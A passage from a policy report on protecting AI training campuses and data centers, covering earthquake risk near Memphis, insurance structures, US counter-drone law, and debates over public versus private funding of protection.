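The trade can make financial sense. Suppose a light hall lets a company start using $3.9 billion of equipment six months earlier, and the chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse. On the five-year basis used earlier, the company gains about $390 million of computing. To cancel out that gain over five years, the light hall would have to raise the yearly chance of losing everything in it by about 2 percentage points. The chips lose value each year, so the break-even increase is higher than this. The calculation leaves out the danger to staff.

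The same reasoning helps explain why few companies build underground. Larry Hall, who sells bunker space, told Jones that an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one above ground.

### Memphis and the New Madrid earthquake zone

xAI put its first large training cluster in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Reusing the building helped the company finish in 122 days, by its own account. Memphis is near the southern end of the New Madrid seismic zone, where several very large earthquakes struck in the winter of 1811–1812.

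The U.S. Geological Survey has estimated a 7 to 10 percent chance of earthquakes of that size in the zone over 50 years, or about 0.7 to 1 percent over five years if the risk is the same every year. The agency's estimate for an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more is 25 to 40 percent over 50 years, or about 3 to 5 percent over five years. A magnitude 6 earthquake at the far end of the zone might do little damage in Memphis.

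Suppose a developer is considering a campus near Memphis that would cost as much as Abilene, $31.2 billion, and assumes that a very large earthquake would destroy it. A 1 percent chance of that loss costs $312 million on average, about as much as 18 idle days. Building there would therefore be worth the earthquake risk if it let the campus open more than 18 days sooner. By this measure, a company that valued speed as highly as xAI could reasonably choose Memphis even if it took the risk seriously.

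A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $31 billion should give that outcome more weight than it gets in an average. A government should also consider how much of the country's computing is in the same zone. West Memphis is across the Mississippi River from Memphis, so one earthquake could disable campuses in both cities, along with the bridges, power lines and gas pipelines that their owners would need in order to recover.

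Some protection is cheap if builders include it from the start, such as anchoring racks and transformers and using flexible joints where pipes enter a building. At an extra cost of $50 million, these measures would pay for themselves if they cut the expected earthquake loss by about a sixth. But operators would not have time to save a checkpoint, because an earthquake gives at most seconds of warning.

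### Property insurance for a multibillion-dollar campus

Property insurance pays to repair or replace a damaged campus, usually up to a fixed limit that is often well below the value of the whole site. Engineers estimate the largest loss that one event is likely to cause, and the owner buys enough coverage for that. A single insurer is unlikely to want the whole risk of a very expensive site, so several divide it. One group might pay the first $500 million of a loss and another the next $500 million.

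If a campus like Abilene had $5 billion of insurance, the policy would cover a fire that destroyed one $3.9 billion building. A tornado that destroyed two would cause $7.8 billion of damage, leaving the owners to pay $2.8 billion. An estimate of the largest likely loss will miss such an event if it is based only on fires that stay within one building.

Policies often have separate terms for storms, hail, floods and earthquakes. An insurer may set a lower coverage limit for one of these hazards, or a deductible (the part of a loss that the owner pays) based on the value of the property. At Abilene's prices, a 2 percent deductible would be $78 million if it were based on the damaged building's value and $624 million if it were based on the entire campus's. Hail can damage roofs and outdoor cooling equipment without harming the chips, so an owner with the larger deductible might receive nothing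 after a serious hailstorm.

Coverage for lost income is harder to arrange for training than for cloud services. A cloud company can use past sales to show what an outage cost, but a company training its own model has no sales from that model yet, and the insurer may not accept an estimate of future earnings. In addition, many policies pay for lost income only if the damage is on the insured property. To be covered for the failure of a substation several miles away, the owner needs an additional clause for interruptions to utility service.

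The developer of a campus, the owner of the chips and the company that uses them may each need their own insurance, because a payout for destroyed chips does not automatically compensate the company whose training run stopped.

Lenders usually require insurance because the campus is collateral for the loan. A typical loan agreement specifies the types and amounts of coverage the borrower must keep, and gives the lender a claim on any large insurance payout. It may also excuse the borrower from buying coverage that insurers do not offer on reasonable terms, in which case the lender may bear part of the risk.

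Owners in the Gulf have found that acts of war need separate insurance coverage. In March 2026, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed that the US government consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies leave a gap. The center's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* presents this as a way to keep companies operating after an attack. The government already shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks under a law passed after September 11, 2001.

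### Who may stop a drone over a US campus

Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so a company in the United States may not shoot one down over its own campus. Private jamming is also illegal. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, an article on a trade site, says private data center operators have no legal way yet to defeat a drone.

Federal officers in the Justice and Homeland Security departments have had the power to act against dangerous drones since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*. State and local police gained similar powers in December 2025, when Congress included the SAFER SKIES Act in its annual defense law. Before then, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, they could not legally bring down a drone.

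DOJ and DHS published the detailed rule for state and local agencies on July 6, 2026. It allows these agencies to detect and track drones and, in some cases, to disable or seize them, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Their officers first need federal training and certification.

Few police agencies have staff trained to disable drones. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026) reports that by July, personnel from only 46 agencies had learned to do so at the FBI's training center in Huntsville, Alabama. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Crenshaw and Roberti, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, want the government to open more training sites. In October, 29 governors also asked for more places at the center and for regional training, according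 to AVweb's *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*.

Even trained officers could arrive too late. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers 5 kilometers in three minutes, so a police team would need to be at or near the campus with its equipment ready. That may be feasible during a specific threat, but keeping a team there all year would be expensive for a rural county.

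It is also unclear whether a training campus qualifies for this protection. The law covers critical infrastructure, which the rule defines as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. A cloud data center that handles payments and hospital records fits that description more easily than a campus whose model has no users yet. Lawmakers at an April 2026 House hearing considered whether data centers should have their own critical-infrastructure designation. According to Skopenow (2026), a security company, witnesses said no federal agency was clearly in charge of the response to an attack on a data center.

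The July rule lists cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors, and radar as equipment that owners may use to watch for drones without special authority. It does not list radio receivers, although these can reveal a drone's position and speed. Crenshaw and Roberti worry that owners will avoid these receivers for fear of breaking wiretapping laws.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has separately proposed letting owners of certain fixed sites apply for drone flight restrictions. Applicants would have to describe drone activity near the site over the previous 24 months and have a way to receive Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone and its location. Crenshaw and Roberti note that people planning an attack are the least likely to broadcast this signal. A restriction would make careless flights less common and suspicious ones easier to recognize, but it would not physically stop a drone.

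The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Five lessons from a cross border drone attack exercise* supports giving owners more control over their airspace but warns that the FAA would collect descriptions of each site's vulnerabilities and security plans, which an attacker could use if they obtained the database.

Federal agencies have had trouble coordinating too. Earlier in 2026, the FAA closed airspace near El Paso after border officers used a counter-drone laser without giving it enough information. Weeks later, Defense Department personnel accidentally shot down a border agency's drone, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon wants to deploy lasers, other counter drone tech in US* (2026). On November 9, five departments signed an agreement to test and use counter-drone technology without endangering other aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising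 civilian safety* (2026) reports that the departments did not publish the text, so the agreement's effect on privately owned campuses is unclear.

Until the law changes, physical barriers are the main protection an owner can provide on its own. Pentagon guidance described in TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* recommends nets and tensioned cables in selected places, without enclosing the entire site. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, suggests screens around exposed generators and ventilation equipment. Such barriers can help against small drones but would do much less against large military drones or missiles.

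### Proposals from the Council on Foreign Relations and CSIS

Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in October that cloud companies in the Gulf cannot reasonably promise customers that strikes will not happen again. He told *Scientific American* that most industry security standards focus on keeping intruders out, and that the industry needs to start planning for drones and missiles. Mint's summary of his analysis emphasizes recovery, including backups and spreading work across several locations. It also includes a call for governments to consider whether rules that keep data within a country make recovery harder.

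CSIS has put more emphasis on the government's role. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, published in November, Rajic (2026) called on policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that house data. The backup insurance Harding proposed in March was part of a broader plan. She wanted the United States to declare that it would treat an attack on critical US companies' assets as an attack on the country. She would leave the companies unnamed, so that the policy could protect many of them without committing Washington to respond in every case. She also wanted intelligence agencies to warn companies sooner and more consistently.

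Better warnings would be useful and fairly cheap, since even an hour's notice would let operators save their work, shut down safely and move staff to shelter. The deterrence policy is riskier. Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked AWS, so a further threat might have made little difference. In peacetime, the policy might discourage an attack, but it could also pull the United States into a war over damage to a commercial building.

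### Who should pay for protection

The main argument for public spending is that an outage can harm people other than the owner. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruptions at data centers could cause failures in other critical systems. It calls for federal security standards, $2 billion of investment in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, and a body to coordinate power, water and data infrastructure. In testimony to a House subcommittee, retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery (2026) also urged Congress to make CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, better able to work with data-center owners.

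An emergency also burdens the local authorities. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that companies should involve police chiefs and sheriffs in planning a data center and help them prepare. Otherwise, a small department may lack both the equipment and the information to respond to a serious threat.

The main objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be protecting some of the world's richest companies from the consequences of their own choices. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises governments not to spend scarce public funds on "a lucrative industry" through energy subsidies, tax cuts or other payments. This advice is about attracting data centers, but the same reasoning applies to guarding them. The industry could afford the $2 billion that the American Security Project wants for the whole country, which is about 6 percent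 of the cost of the Abilene campus.

Free protection could also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Suppose a campus worth $31.2 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If the government promised to cover that loss without charging a premium, the promise would be worth $312 million a year to the owner, who would have little financial reason to choose a safer country. A premium that reflected the risk would remove most of this subsidy and preserve the incentive to build somewhere safer.

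The public-interest case for protection is weaker for training than for cloud services, because the owner bears most of the loss when a training run stops. If a country's lead in AI is itself a public good, as some people would argue, the case for protecting training depends on how much a delay at one company would reduce that lead, and a rival American company might gain from the delay.

Nuclear power offers a possible model for dividing the cost of protection. US nuclear plants must keep their own armed guards and defend against a specified level of attack, but they do not have to defend against an enemy state. Under a similar arrangement, owners of training campuses would pay for walls, spare equipment and off-site checkpoints. The government would handle threats that private companies cannot legally or practically stop, and could charge owners for protection dedicated to a particular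 site.
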